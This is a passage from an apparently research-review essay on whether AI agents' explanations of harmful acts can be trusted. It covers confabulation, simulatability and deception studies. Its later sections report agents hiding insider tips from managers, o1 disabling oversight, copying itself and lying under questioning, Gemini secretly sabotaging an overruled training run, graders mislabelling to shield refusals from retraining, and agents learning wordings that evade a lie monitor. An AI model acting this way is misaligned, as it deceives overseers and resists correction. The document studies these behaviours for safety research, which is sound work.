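In one model, putting the claim in brackets or in a tag without any role label also helped, so part of this effect comes from setting the claim apart. The models had often worked out the right answer without mentioning the error. So an agent that leaves a mistake out of its explanation may have the information needed to recognise it, and may point it out if someone else appears to have made it.

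### Changing only the description

If an agent says it panicked, its report should depend on its state, not on how someone has labelled the tools around it. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) turns this idea into a test of semantic invariance, which means that a self-report stays the same when only the description of a situation changes.

Szeider gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 the impossible task of submitting data to a system that rejected every attempt for a new reason. With each tool call, the models had to rate their own strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). Some runs included a tool that supposedly cleared "accumulated state" and returned the model to a baseline, but did not affect the task. Control runs offered a neutral tool for checking the system's status.

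After a model used the supposed reset, its next rating fell by 1.17 points on average. The drop ranged from 0.38 points for GPT-5.1, whose ratings were already low, to 1.52 for Gemini. None of the 200 runs in the full set of experiments completed the task. The models chose when to call the reset tool, so they might have called it when their ratings had peaked and would have fallen anyway. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Opus's ratings fell by 1.48 points after the reset but didn't change after the neutral tool, a status check.

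Most of the drop in ratings came from the tool's description. When Szeider kept the soothing description but made the tool's reply neutral, ratings still fell by 1.29 points. Telling the models to ignore such language and rate only their progress didn't eliminate the drop in Gemini or Grok. Opus stopped using the tool under this instruction, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely to judge the effect.

Szeider gives two interpretations. The models may have written whatever fitted the story of a reset, or the description may have changed something inside them that they reported accurately, much as a sugar pill can reduce a patient's pain. Either way, the ratings were a poor guide to how the task was going. The experiment covered states such as strain, not reasons for a harmful act, so it is more relevant to "I panicked" than to "I misread the instruction". It suggests that writing "that must have been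 a stressful moment" to an agent could affect whether it says it panicked.

### The most fluent confession

Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, compared models' detailed diagnoses of their own bias with their performance. Six models read three handwritten exam answers about happiness and tried to match them to their writers, aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer, and several models attributed it to an adult. In 603 sessions, Lee then revealed the true ages and asked the model to explain its choices.

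| Model | Accuracy without added context | Average stated confidence | Explanations mentioning stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

Random guessing would give 33% accuracy. DeepSeek V4's explanations named stereotyping far more often than any other model's, yet it had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence. Of its 114 explanations, 108 opened by thanking the user. Lee concludes that the bias had the most control over the model that named it most fluently.

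DeepSeek may have criticized itself partly because it made more mistakes and so had more to explain, but GPT-4o was about as inaccurate and hardly ever mentioned stereotypes. The two models seem to differ more in how they write apologies than in how biased they are. An investigator could therefore learn little about either model's bias from whether it said it was biased.

The study used only three texts on one topic, which is an important limitation. Lee also counted a word stem, and that count can't distinguish self-blame from other uses of the word. Each session was separate, so DeepSeek couldn't apply its diagnosis to the next attempt. The results show that a fluent confession can accompany poor judgment, but not that it usually does.

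### Ten samples of one excuse

If an investigator asks an agent the same question ten times from the same transcript and gets the same excuse each time, the agreement deserves less confidence than matching accounts from ten people who saw an accident from different places. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) explains that the text so far determines the model's internal state. Ten runs of the same model on the same transcript and question therefore begin to differ only when the software picks the words of the answer at random.

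Shkolnikov illustrates this with a guessing game. A user tells a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE", then later asks for the number. Suppose the software always picks the most likely token until that last question, so every game reaches the same state. If it then picks tokens at random, the model can answer 7 in one game and 3 in another. Because the games shared the same state, they can't have contained different secret choices before the answer. Similarly, an agent's reason for deleting a table need not have existed before somebody asked for it. Turning off the randomness doesn't solve this, because the question still changes the state before the model answers.

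In the earlier invented example, agents gave the excuse after 80% of sought harms and 90% of accidental ones, so hearing it once lowered the probability of sought harm from 10% to about 9%. If we treated ten such answers as independent, the probability would fall to about 3%.

That calculation assumes that every transcript of a sought harm produces the excuse at the same rate, as does every transcript of an accident. Transcripts probably differ. If p is the rate for a particular transcript, then

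P(ten excuses | harm sought) = E[p¹⁰ | harm sought]

where E is the average over all transcripts of sought harm. If p is 0.8 for every transcript, the result is about 0.11. If p is 1 for 80% of transcripts and 0 for the rest, the result is 0.8, the same as for a single excuse. If accidents follow the same all-or-nothing pattern at 90%, the ratio stays at 0.80 / 0.90 and the other nine answers add nothing. Ten samples are a good way to estimate p for one transcript, but the investigator still needs to know how p differs between sought and accidental harm.

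The investigator learns more about reliability from disagreement between the samples. If six answers say that the agent misread the rule and four say that it understood the rule and ignored it, at least four of the ten are wrong, because both explanations can't be true of the same act. The majority could be wrong. Some differences are compatible, as when one answer mentions an error message and another a missing warning, since both may have contributed. If rewording the question changes the answers, at least part of the explanation comes from the wording.

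### Taking an account that can carry information

An investigator should save the whole session, including any reasoning, before anyone questions the agent. There is some evidence for this. When Wu removed the models' stated reasons from the conversation and left only their choices, four of the fifteen models became significantly more likely to accept false claims about what they had chosen. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still detected nearly all the false claims and one improved, so keeping the session won't help with every model. It is also reasonable to ask each question in a fresh copy of the saved session, because otherwise the agent's first answer would become part of the input for its second.

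The next step, before telling the agent about the damage, is to ask it what it did. If it then names the deleted table, the questioner can't have supplied that detail. This is only a reasonable precaution, since none of these studies compares accounts given before and after the agent is told about the damage. Stopping there is also risky, because the Cincinnati agent's unprompted message left out both the damage and the order it had disobeyed.

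Investigators should ask open questions, such as "What led to this command?", before making accusations. The false admissions in response to yes-or-no questions support this only indirectly, because Cooney and colleagues didn't compare yes-or-no questions with open ones. An open question may miss something that a specific one would bring out, so investigators can ask about a particular rule or warning later. They should then give less weight to any admission that merely repeats the question.

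The best-supported check is to vary the wording of the question and the fault it suggests. "Hidden" and "secret" produced opposite answers in Llama, and a tool's description shifted the ratings of all four models that Szeider tested. The investigator can suggest carelessness in one copy of the session, a deliberate choice in another and a software fault in a third. It also helps to suggest a fault that the log rules out, such as ignoring a second warning when there was only one. If the agent apologises for that too, its other admissions deserve little weight. Passing this check would show only that the agent resists one kind of suggestion, and its stated reason could still be wrong.

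Finally, the investigator can give the same transcript to another model and ask why the agent acted as it did. This is a reasonable control for what any reader could infer from the transcript, though nobody has shown that it can separate true explanations from invented ones. The wording of the question can affect the answer, because models treat work differently when it is presented as their own. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that a model's bias towards keeping an earlier answer largely disappeared when the researchers attributed that answer to another model. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models acting as monitors judge work more leniently when it is presented as their own.

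The second model should therefore answer twice, once as if it had performed the actions and once as an outside reader. Any difference between its two answers shows how much the assigned role matters. If it gives the agent's excuse in both roles, the excuse could have come from the transcript alone. If the original agent's answer differs from the second model's, the difference would be worth testing, though it might only reflect different training.

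## Do self-explanations help predict what the model will do next?

An agent's explanation of one deletion can be wrong and still help people predict the next. Suppose an agent writes, "I reset the database because the error looked urgent." An unlucky token choice may have mattered more than the error in that episode. But if the model resets databases far more often when an error message contains the word "urgent", anyone who believes the explanation will predict its behaviour better. An explanation can also be correct but of little help in predicting later runs, as when an agent accurately reports that it mistyped a table's name.

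Researchers measure how much an explanation reveals about a model's policy by testing whether it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour in related situations. They call this counterfactual simulatability. They don't need to know the true cause of any single act, because they can run the model and check the predictions.

### A score for explanations

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applies this test to 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model answered questions with two possible answers and explained its choices. Six of the seven datasets consist of short records, from which the models had to say whether a patient had heart disease, diabetes or a recurrence of breast cancer, whether an employee would soon leave, whether a person earned more than $50,000, or whether a bank customer would open a deposit account. The seventh, Moral Machines,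 contains dilemmas about self-driving cars.

The researchers paired each question with a similar one. For the records, the second question used another entry from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, such as the patient's age. They drew 1,000 pairs from each dataset, 7,000 in all. Five language models then acted as predictors. Each saw the first question, the model's answer to it and the second question, and had to predict the model's answer to the second question, once without the model's explanation and once with it.

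The paper's measure is the Normalized Simulatability Gain:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose predictors are right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% of the time with them (these figures are invented). The gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 0.30, so the explanations removed 30% of the predictors' errors. A gain of 1 would mean they removed every error, and a negative gain would mean they added errors.

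All 18 models scored above zero on average, from 11% for the smallest Qwen model to 37% for Gemma 3 4B. Claude Opus 4.5's explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 74% to 81%, a score of 28%. Scores rose steadily with size among the Qwen models but showed no clear trend among the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models. Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 12 points when the model had reported high confidence in its answer, compared with 4.5 points when it had reported low confidence, even though the high-confidence answers were less often correct.

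Some of the gain came from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect too much change. When a model had kept its old answer, predictors without explanations wrongly predicted a new one 17% to 39% of the time, depending on the predictor. Explanations cut this to between 12% and 20%. Almost any sensible explanation might do that by making the original answer look well founded, even if the model that gave the answer didn't write it.

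### What another model's explanation achieves

The researchers tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

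Models' own explanations helped predictors more than other models' explanations did in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. But other models' explanations achieved 88% to 95% of the gain, so another model could have provided most of what helped the predictors.

One employee record shows where the remaining advantage can come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that the employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on the employee's short time at the company, while Claude's combined low salary, junior position, age and education. In the altered record, the employee had been there longer and was better educated. All five predictors got GPT-5.2's answer to this version right when given its own explanation, and none did when given Claude's.

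The paper takes this advantage as evidence of privileged access, but there are other possible causes. A model that reasons before answering may draw on that reasoning when it explains itself, and an outsider doesn't have it. This can't fully explain the advantage, because the Gemma models don't reason before answering and still had a small one, and GPT-5.2 kept an advantage with its reasoning switched off.

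Similarity between models is harder to rule out. It seemed to explain most of a model's advantage in one test by Li and colleagues. Two models that give the same weight to salary will tend to mention salary in their explanations, even if neither can inspect its own reasons. The researchers took the substitute explanations only from other model families, so their comparison can't separate self-knowledge from similarity within a family. A test that used explanations from closely related models could separate the two.

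The test also differs from an incident in timing, because the models gave their answers and explanations together, in random order. An explanation that comes first can shape the answer, which makes the two more consistent. An agent that explains a deletion afterwards can't change the deletion to match its explanation.

### Explanations that misled every predictor

For the ten models with a figure listed in the paper, all five predictors were wrong in 6% to 15% of cases even though they had the explanation. The paper calls these explanations highly misleading, which is a little harsh, because the count includes cases the predictors would have got wrong anyway and cases in which the model's answers were inconsistent.

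In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car with failed brakes should go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". The researchers then swapped the men and the women. Following that principle would have meant going straight on again, but GPT-5.2 swerved into the men. The men died in both versions, so gender probably influenced the choice, although GPT-5.2's explanation didn't mention it. The model answered each version only once, so chance could have affected the result, but Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same in this dilemma.

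Explanations helped least on these dilemmas, where the average score was 6%, compared with 43% for diabetes. All four Gemma models scored below zero, and Gemma 3 12B scored −30%, which means its explanations increased the predictors' errors by nearly a third. The datasets differ in many ways, so the moral content may not be the reason for the low scores. But the two models tested on questions about social stereotypes also scored low, at 3% and 9%. This is discouraging for anyone investigating harm, because an agent that has to choose between finishing its job and protecting somebody's data probably faces a decision more like these dilemmas than like the diabetes questions.

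### People become surer but hardly more accurate

The predictors in that study were language models, but the people who read an agent's apology are often its users. Hong and Roth (2026) tested 28 people in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* Participants saw a yes-or-no question and the answer given by a "robot" (GPT-4), then predicted its answer to an altered question. They made these predictions first without the robot's explanations and then with them.

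Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5. Some explanations were persuasive but irrelevant. To illustrate how people abandoned correct predictions for wrong ones, Hong and Roth describe a participant who read GPT-4's comparison of mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and concluded that the model would judge police officers to be in danger. Someone who reads an agent's fluent account of a deletion could also feel much surer of what the agent will do next without being much better at predicting it.

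The same kinds of explanation helped language models far more, raising accuracy by about 30 points for a weaker model and about 15 for a stronger one. The models' predictions matched the human participants' only about 60% of the time, so a gain measured with model predictors may not carry over to people. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, stronger predictors also gained less, about 5 points compared with 11 or 12 for the weaker ones. But they had fewer errors to correct, and explanations still removed nearly a quarter of them.

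Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found another weakness of model predictors in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, which examined a related test where language models predict the output of text classifiers. The predictors often solved the classification problem themselves. On several datasets they scored above 70% with no explanation and no examples of the classifier's behaviour, and adding explanations changed few predictions. When the researchers hid the category names to prevent this, the best-scoring explanations merely revealed those names.

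NSG is less affected by this problem because it subtracts how well predictors do without an explanation. But a low score doesn't distinguish a poor explanation from a good one that the predictor ignored. The form of an explanation also matters. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) found that explanations built from whole sentences improved exact predictions by up to 17 points, while those built from single tokens helped least. An agent's "I was careless" may therefore score badly even if it is true, because it is too vague to help a predictor much.

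### Explaining unusual behaviour

*Would this change your answer?* comes closer to questioning an agent after an incident. The researchers used a language model to pick out unexpected behaviour in a set of mostly real chatbot conversations. An investigating model then edited the prompts and reran them to see what the behaviour depended on. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a short function in 26 of 30 answers. The function's parameters were called "max" and "min", and when the investigating model renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. In another, a model invented a file name for a tool call because its instructions told it to reply with "NO other text". Without that rule, it pointed out that the file was missing.

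The researchers then asked two Qwen models, after the event, why they had behaved as they did. They gave the explanations and the transcript to five predictors, including Claude Opus 4.8, but the explanations did not improve the predictions. After training on the results of earlier investigations, the Qwen models gave explanations that helped weak predictors but made the strongest ones less accurate, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

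The paper suggests that the tasks may account for the difference from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. A patient record has about a dozen features, and a model can name the few that mattered, whereas a long conversation contains many possible causes, including odd ones such as a parameter's name. This test included only Qwen models, so stronger models might explain themselves better. Still, an unexpected deletion in a long coding session is more like these conversations than like a patient record, so the negative result is probably the better guide to how useful an agent's explanation is.

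### Knowledge of trained habits

A model can also describe its general habits without explaining any particular act. This self-knowledge doesn't require memory of any act, because it is about the model's policy, which every copy shares.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models to predict features of their own answers without giving the answers. For example, a model had to say whether the next number it wrote in a sequence would be even, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. At first the models did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Training GPT-4o on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour raised its accuracy on new sets of questions from 32.6% to 49.4%. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted Llama's, after both had trained on the same facts about Llama.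 When the researchers changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions shifted towards the new behaviour, although they had not trained it on any facts about the change.

The models may have done this by self-simulation, working out the answer internally and then reporting one feature of it. Singh and colleagues point out that this would use privileged access without requiring the models to monitor their own states. It would also explain why the method failed for long outputs such as stories. An agent starting a job can't work out in a single step what it will do after fifty commands whose results it hasn't seen.

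In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of risk-seeking or risk-averse choices and found that the models could then describe their new attitude to risk without any examples in the prompt. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether such reports could be more precise. They invented 100 characters, each with a different kind of decision to make. "Macbeth", for instance, was choosing a condo. They gave each character random weights for five attributes, such as ceiling height, so that a model could not use common sense to guess whether Macbeth liked high ceilings. They then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights.

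The researchers used thousands of new choices to work out the weights the models were actually using. In separate sessions, they asked the models to state those weights. The correlation between stated and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The original models, which had not learned the preferences, scored 0.10 and −0.01. Training the models to report the weights of half the characters raised the correlation for the other half to about 0.75. It also improved the models' reports about preferences that the researchers had not trained into them.

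A correlation of 0.54 means that the stated weights account for about 29% of the variation in the actual ones. This is impressive for preferences that nobody had described to the models, but a developer who relied on the stated weights would still have many wrong expectations. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. A model that learns to make risky choices may also learn to describe itself as risk-seeking, without inspecting its own workings when asked. That description would be just as useful for predicting behaviour, as long as it stayed accurate.

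However, a model can learn a habit without learning to describe it accurately. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, trained a model to imitate flips of 100 biased coins. They told it the bias of half the coins and showed it only flips of the rest. It learned to produce heads at suitable rates for all of them, but its statements about the coins whose bias it hadn't been told were less accurate than giving the average bias every time (R² = −0.40, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the average). The researchers then rewarded the model for statements that matched its own flips, and R² rose to 0.60.

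They used the same method on rules about refusing harmful requests. After training, an outside model that read the rules predicted refusals correctly 92% of the time, up from 36%. The method can also be reversed to reward behaviour that matches the stated rule, which cut the model's failures on a test of harmful requests from 15% to 0.5%. A developer could perhaps use this reversed method to train an agent to act on statements such as "I will ask before deleting anything again".

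Two other findings suggest limits to what a model can reveal when asked general questions about itself. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that very small changes to a model can make it aware of a trained behaviour, but that this awareness is specific to one domain. An agent that accurately describes its habits in conversation might therefore fail to describe its habits in a command line. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) found that models failed to judge their own sampling temperature, so they may also be bad at judging how often they will do something rare.

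### From quiz answers to deleted databases

These results come mostly from tasks in which a model gives a single answer. An agent can make hundreds of decisions in one run, each depending on what earlier commands returned. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a gap between what models predict and how they act. In one coordination game, models can state that the players should take turns and then not do it. An agent might sincerely predict that it will ask before deleting anything and still not ask when a job goes wrong.

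Explanations also become less useful for prediction as the new situation differs more from the one explained. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that the tested model's explanations scored lower when the altered records differed from the originals in more features. An agent's account of a deletion should therefore be most useful for predicting what it would do in a nearly identical job. The owner often has a harder question, such as whether to trust the same model with different work.

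Self-explanations may help least in predicting rare acts, and a good NSG score doesn't rule this out, because NSG is an average. In the earlier invented example, explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%. If that example covers 1,000 situations and the agent destroys data in 20 of them, the predictors still make 140 errors with explanations. Those errors could include all 20 destructive cases, and the score would still be 0.30.

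*Would this change your answer?* covers only behaviour that occurred in at least 30% of answers, because its researchers could not measure rarer behaviour reliably with so few reruns. That threshold would have excluded the forbidden workaround that Kimi K2 Thinking used in 13% of runs of its coding job. Yet most companies would not accept a model that destroyed data in even 1% of its jobs.

### The missing experiment

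None of these studies collected explanations from agents that had caused damage and scored them by how well they predicted further runs. Such an experiment looks feasible. Researchers would run agents on realistic jobs in a sealed copy of a company's systems and save the complete state at every step. When an agent destroyed something, they would ask it why, using an open question. They would then change the job, altering factors the agent had mentioned in some versions and factors it had not mentioned in others. One version might label the database as live, another might remove an error message, and a third might move the job to a different kind of system.

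Before anyone ran these versions, people and language models would predict how often the agent would cause damage in each. Different groups of predictors would receive different information.

| What the predictors receive | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The log alone | Measures what anyone can predict without an explanation |
| The log and the agent's explanation | Shows whether the explanation helps |
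| The log and an explanation by an unrelated model | Shows whether any capable reader could have supplied the same help |
| The log and an explanation by a close relative of the agent's model | Shows whether similarity accounts for any remaining advantage |

Since the predictions would be rates rather than yes-or-no answers, the score would need a small change. One option is

gain = 1 − (squared error with explanation / squared error without)

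Like NSG, this gain is the share of prediction error that the explanation removes. Suppose an agent deletes data in 10% of reruns. Predictors with only the log estimate 40%, and those who also have the explanation estimate 20%. The squared errors are 0.09 and 0.01, so the gain is about 0.89. The researchers should report the gain separately for destructive and harmless runs, because a high gain on harmless runs could otherwise hide a low gain on destructive ones.

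The main obstacle is the number of runs required. If an agent destroys data in 1% of runs, researchers need about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. They need more than 1,000 runs of each version to tell a 2% rate from a 4% rate with reasonable confidence. They could shorten each rerun by starting from a saved point shortly before the damage, but they would then miss any cause that acted earlier in the episode.

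A high score would not prove that an explanation was right about the original deletion. The explanation could help predictors by accurately describing the model's habits, even if those habits didn't cause the deletion. A score near zero would be more immediately useful, because if agents' explanations added almost nothing to what the log shows, companies could stop using them to judge whether an agent is safe to put back to work.

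## Would an agent that meant the harm say so?

An agent's explanation can also mislead people because the agent is lying. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) counts a wrong answer as a lie only when the speaker knows the right one, which an agent that confabulates does not. By this standard, the Gemini agent that told its user his files had gone "to an unknown location" was probably not lying, because it had tried to fetch them from a folder that didn't exist.

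Researchers haven't settled whether language models have intentions. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) avoids the question by drawing on research on animal behaviour. It defines deception as any misrepresentation that can change what the recipient does, typically to the deceiver's benefit. An investigator can look for this in a model's behaviour by checking whom a false statement helps and whether the model stops making it when it no longer helps.

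Lying about a harm is separate from intending it. An agent may lie about a table it deleted by mistake so that its job looks finished, or delete the table on purpose and then confabulate an innocent reason. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception by language models, distinguishes post-hoc rationalisations from "benign explanations masking hidden directives". An agent could say "I misread the instruction" in either case, but its answers to further questions should differ between the two.

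| | If the agent is confabulating | If the agent is lying |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the errors | Any, including towards blame it doesn't deserve | Towards what its goal needs the questioner to believe |
| An obvious cause in the transcript | It will often mention it | It will leave it out if the cause is incriminating |
| The false answer stops being useful | It gives much the same answer | It gives a different answer, usually a truer one |

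These are expectations, and an agent's habit of agreeing with the questioner could make them harder to tell apart. The last row is the most useful because researchers can change what a false answer would achieve while keeping everything else the same.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested models that were grading another model's conduct. The models read transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an order, such as to help maintain a system for surveillance of citizens, and labelled each one "compliant" or "non-compliant". The right label was always "non-compliant". When the prompt said that developers would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" to train the refusals away, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of calls. When the prompt said this about transcripts labelled "compliant" instead, the rate fell to 3.3%. The transcripts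 were the same, so misreading them can't explain the difference.

Some of the Claude models argued that refusing a bad order complied with their developer's rules, so not every wrong label was a plain lie. The researchers had also chosen transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend. Four models from other companies mislabelled 1% to 14% of them. Nobody has yet published the same test on agents explaining damage they caused.

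### The trader that hid a tip

In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn ran the best-known early test of whether a language model lies about its own misconduct. They put a model in charge of a simulated firm's investments and gave it a tip about an unannounced merger, so that trading on the tip would be insider trading. The model decided whether to trade and reported its reasons to its manager, who then asked directly whether it had known about the merger.

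Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, reran the test on seven models from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families. They varied the pressure on the agent and its general instructions, which ranged from ethical to ruthless, but never told it to use the tip or hide it. Agents working alone traded on the tip in 35.4% of runs. Of those that traded, 90.8% hid the tip in their report, and 96.5% of those still hid it when questioned. About 88% of the agents that traded therefore deceived their manager both in the report and under questioning.

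These false reports look more like lies than confabulations. Any outsider who read the transcript would name the tip as a likely reason for the trade, yet the reports left it out. In one run, Llama-3.1-70B wrote in its private reasoning that it had used "insider information from Sally" and needed a deceptive reply. It then told the manager that its algorithms had spotted strong potential. A model might also omit the tip because it is imitating ordinary trading reports, which cite market analysis, but that can't explain a reply the model had just described as deceptive.

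Teams did worse. When three agents shared the work of gathering information, recommending and deciding, they traded on the tip in 68.2% of runs and deceived the manager to the end in 62.2%. A language model classified all these outcomes, so the figures may be slightly off.

### o1 under questioning

OpenAI's *o1 system card* (December 2024) reported tests by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems. Apollo gave o1 a goal, usually with an instruction to pursue it strongly. While working, the model came across clear evidence that its developers or users wanted something else. Apollo checked whether it acted covertly, then confronted it in interviews.

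In each cell, the first figure is how often the model performed the act, and the second is how often it deceived the interviewer after doing so.

| Covert act | o1-preview | o1 | o1 without the instruction to pursue its goal strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling oversight | 4%, then 0% | 5%, then 98% | 1%, then 80% |
| Trying to copy itself elsewhere | 2%, then 0% | 2%, then 100% | Never did it |
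| Secretly changing data | 26%, then 71% | 19%, then 99% | 6%, then 95% |

The two models disabled oversight about equally often, but o1 nearly always deceived Apollo about it and o1-preview never did. How often a model misbehaves therefore doesn't reliably predict whether it will admit to misbehaving. The percentages for the rarer acts are probably based on few cases. Apollo also built the scenarios so that covert action was the best way to reach the goal, so the percentages don't show how often the models would behave this way in everyday use.

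In one interview, o1 said it didn't know how the oversight had been disabled. OpenAI notes that the answer was in o1's context window, so o1 wasn't confabulating to fill in missing information. Apollo also found that o1 mostly kept up its deception when the summaries of its earlier reasoning were no longer in its context, so it wasn't just continuing a plan it could reread. For a model like this, "I don't know how that happened" barely lowers the probability that the model sought the harm, because it says this after almost every deliberate act.

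### Concealment by newer models

Some newer models conceal deliberate acts until somebody asks the right question. In another of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent at an AI company. The project lead had overruled its objections to a training run that would remove a model's internal representations of introspection. Gemini reasoned that cancelling the job would alert the team, so it decided to "intervene subtly". It planted a file of zeros, which the training program loaded in place of the approved data, so the run removed nothing. Gemini then reported that the run had succeeded and didn't mention the file.

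Gemini disclosed the zeros only after the project lead asked about specific facts she could check, namely whether the run had used the approved data and whether the summary had left out any local changes. It said it had put its own assessment above her directives and hidden its actions, and that her questions had "left me no room to lie by omission". Gemini thus admitted its purpose as well as the act, and the admission agrees with what it had written before the sabotage.

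Most of the other models disclosed what they had done. Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times on each of 12 models, and their counts add up to 100 unauthorised interventions. The models told the team about 88 of these, and Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out 11 of the 12 covert ones. So an agent that deliberately overrides its instructions often says so. But these agents were acting on an ethical objection, and they might be less open about an act they couldn't defend on ethical grounds. The researchers had also searched for scenarios that would produce this behaviour, and in 12 of its 20 runs Gemini voiced a suspicion that it was being tested.

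METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, looked for deception in work not designed to provoke it. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* describes 44 cases, collected for a risk report published in May 2026, in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. In 25, the agent went beyond its task and took some step to avoid detection or conceal what it had done. In 5, its steps could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent managed to disable monitoring or erase the evidence from its logs, so routine checks could have caught every case.

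The proportion of 25 in 44 is not a rate of lying, because METR included only the most interesting of the more than 100 cheating solutions it found in its own evaluations. Another 21 cases came from documents that Anthropic published about its models. Worse cases may also be missing. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the four participating companies could withhold non-public information or leave the exercise without anyone announcing it.

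An agent that lies about a deleted database may be hiding a failed job, so the lie alone doesn't show that it wanted the data gone. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

Agents can also tamper with the evidence when a real person objects. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes a 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to pressure a software maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The institute had switched off the developers' cybersafety filters, but it hadn't told the agent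 to deceive anyone. Because the agent made the edits after being challenged, they are hard to explain as confabulation.

Denial is harder to interpret when researchers ask about a model's general habits instead of one act. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models asked directly how they would behave understated their harmful behaviour, and on two benchmarks they denied it almost every time. The researchers also tried a survey method in which respondents give only a count, so that no single answer incriminates them. This method did not reveal the behaviour that direct questions had missed. It should have helped if the models had known their habits and were hiding them, so ignorance probably explains many of the denials.

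### Admitting the act and changing the motive

An agent that meant the harm can also admit the act, which the log would prove anyway, and lie about the reason. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, call this "intent sanitization". In their example, the agent admits what it did but claims a malicious act was an honest mistake.

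The researchers found such excuses while training small models in role-play scenarios where the agent had a bad goal or a mistake to hide. In one comparison method, a fixed monitor penalised any deception it caught. Deception fell at first and then rose sharply, because the models came across wordings the monitor missed and training reinforced them. The paper gives no rate for this particular excuse, but it shows how a developer who punishes detected lies could end up teaching an agent to write "I misread the instruction" after a deliberate act.

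### Rewarding only honesty

OpenAI has tried to remove that incentive by training a model to confess. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a report after its answer when a system message asks for one. The model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the report for honesty alone. An admission can't lower the reward for the original answer, so a model that cheated can keep that reward and get another for admitting that it cheated.

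OpenAI gives a false-negative rate of 4.4%, averaged over tests designed to induce misbehaviour. This does not mean that 4.4% of failures went unconfessed. It is the share of all cases in which the model failed to comply and also didn't confess:

P(failed and silent) = P(failed) × P(silent | failed)

Someone investigating a known failure needs to know what share of the model's failures go unconfessed, which could be much larger than the share of all cases that are unconfessed failures. It would be 8.8% if the model had failed in half of all cases, and 22% if it had failed in a fifth.

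In one experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge that the model could fool. The model had to write sentences with set numbers of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write the required number after each sentence whether or not it was correct. For example, it put "(12)" after a sentence of 11 words. As training went on, the judge became worse at detecting failures in the answers. The same judge also scored the confessions, yet these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

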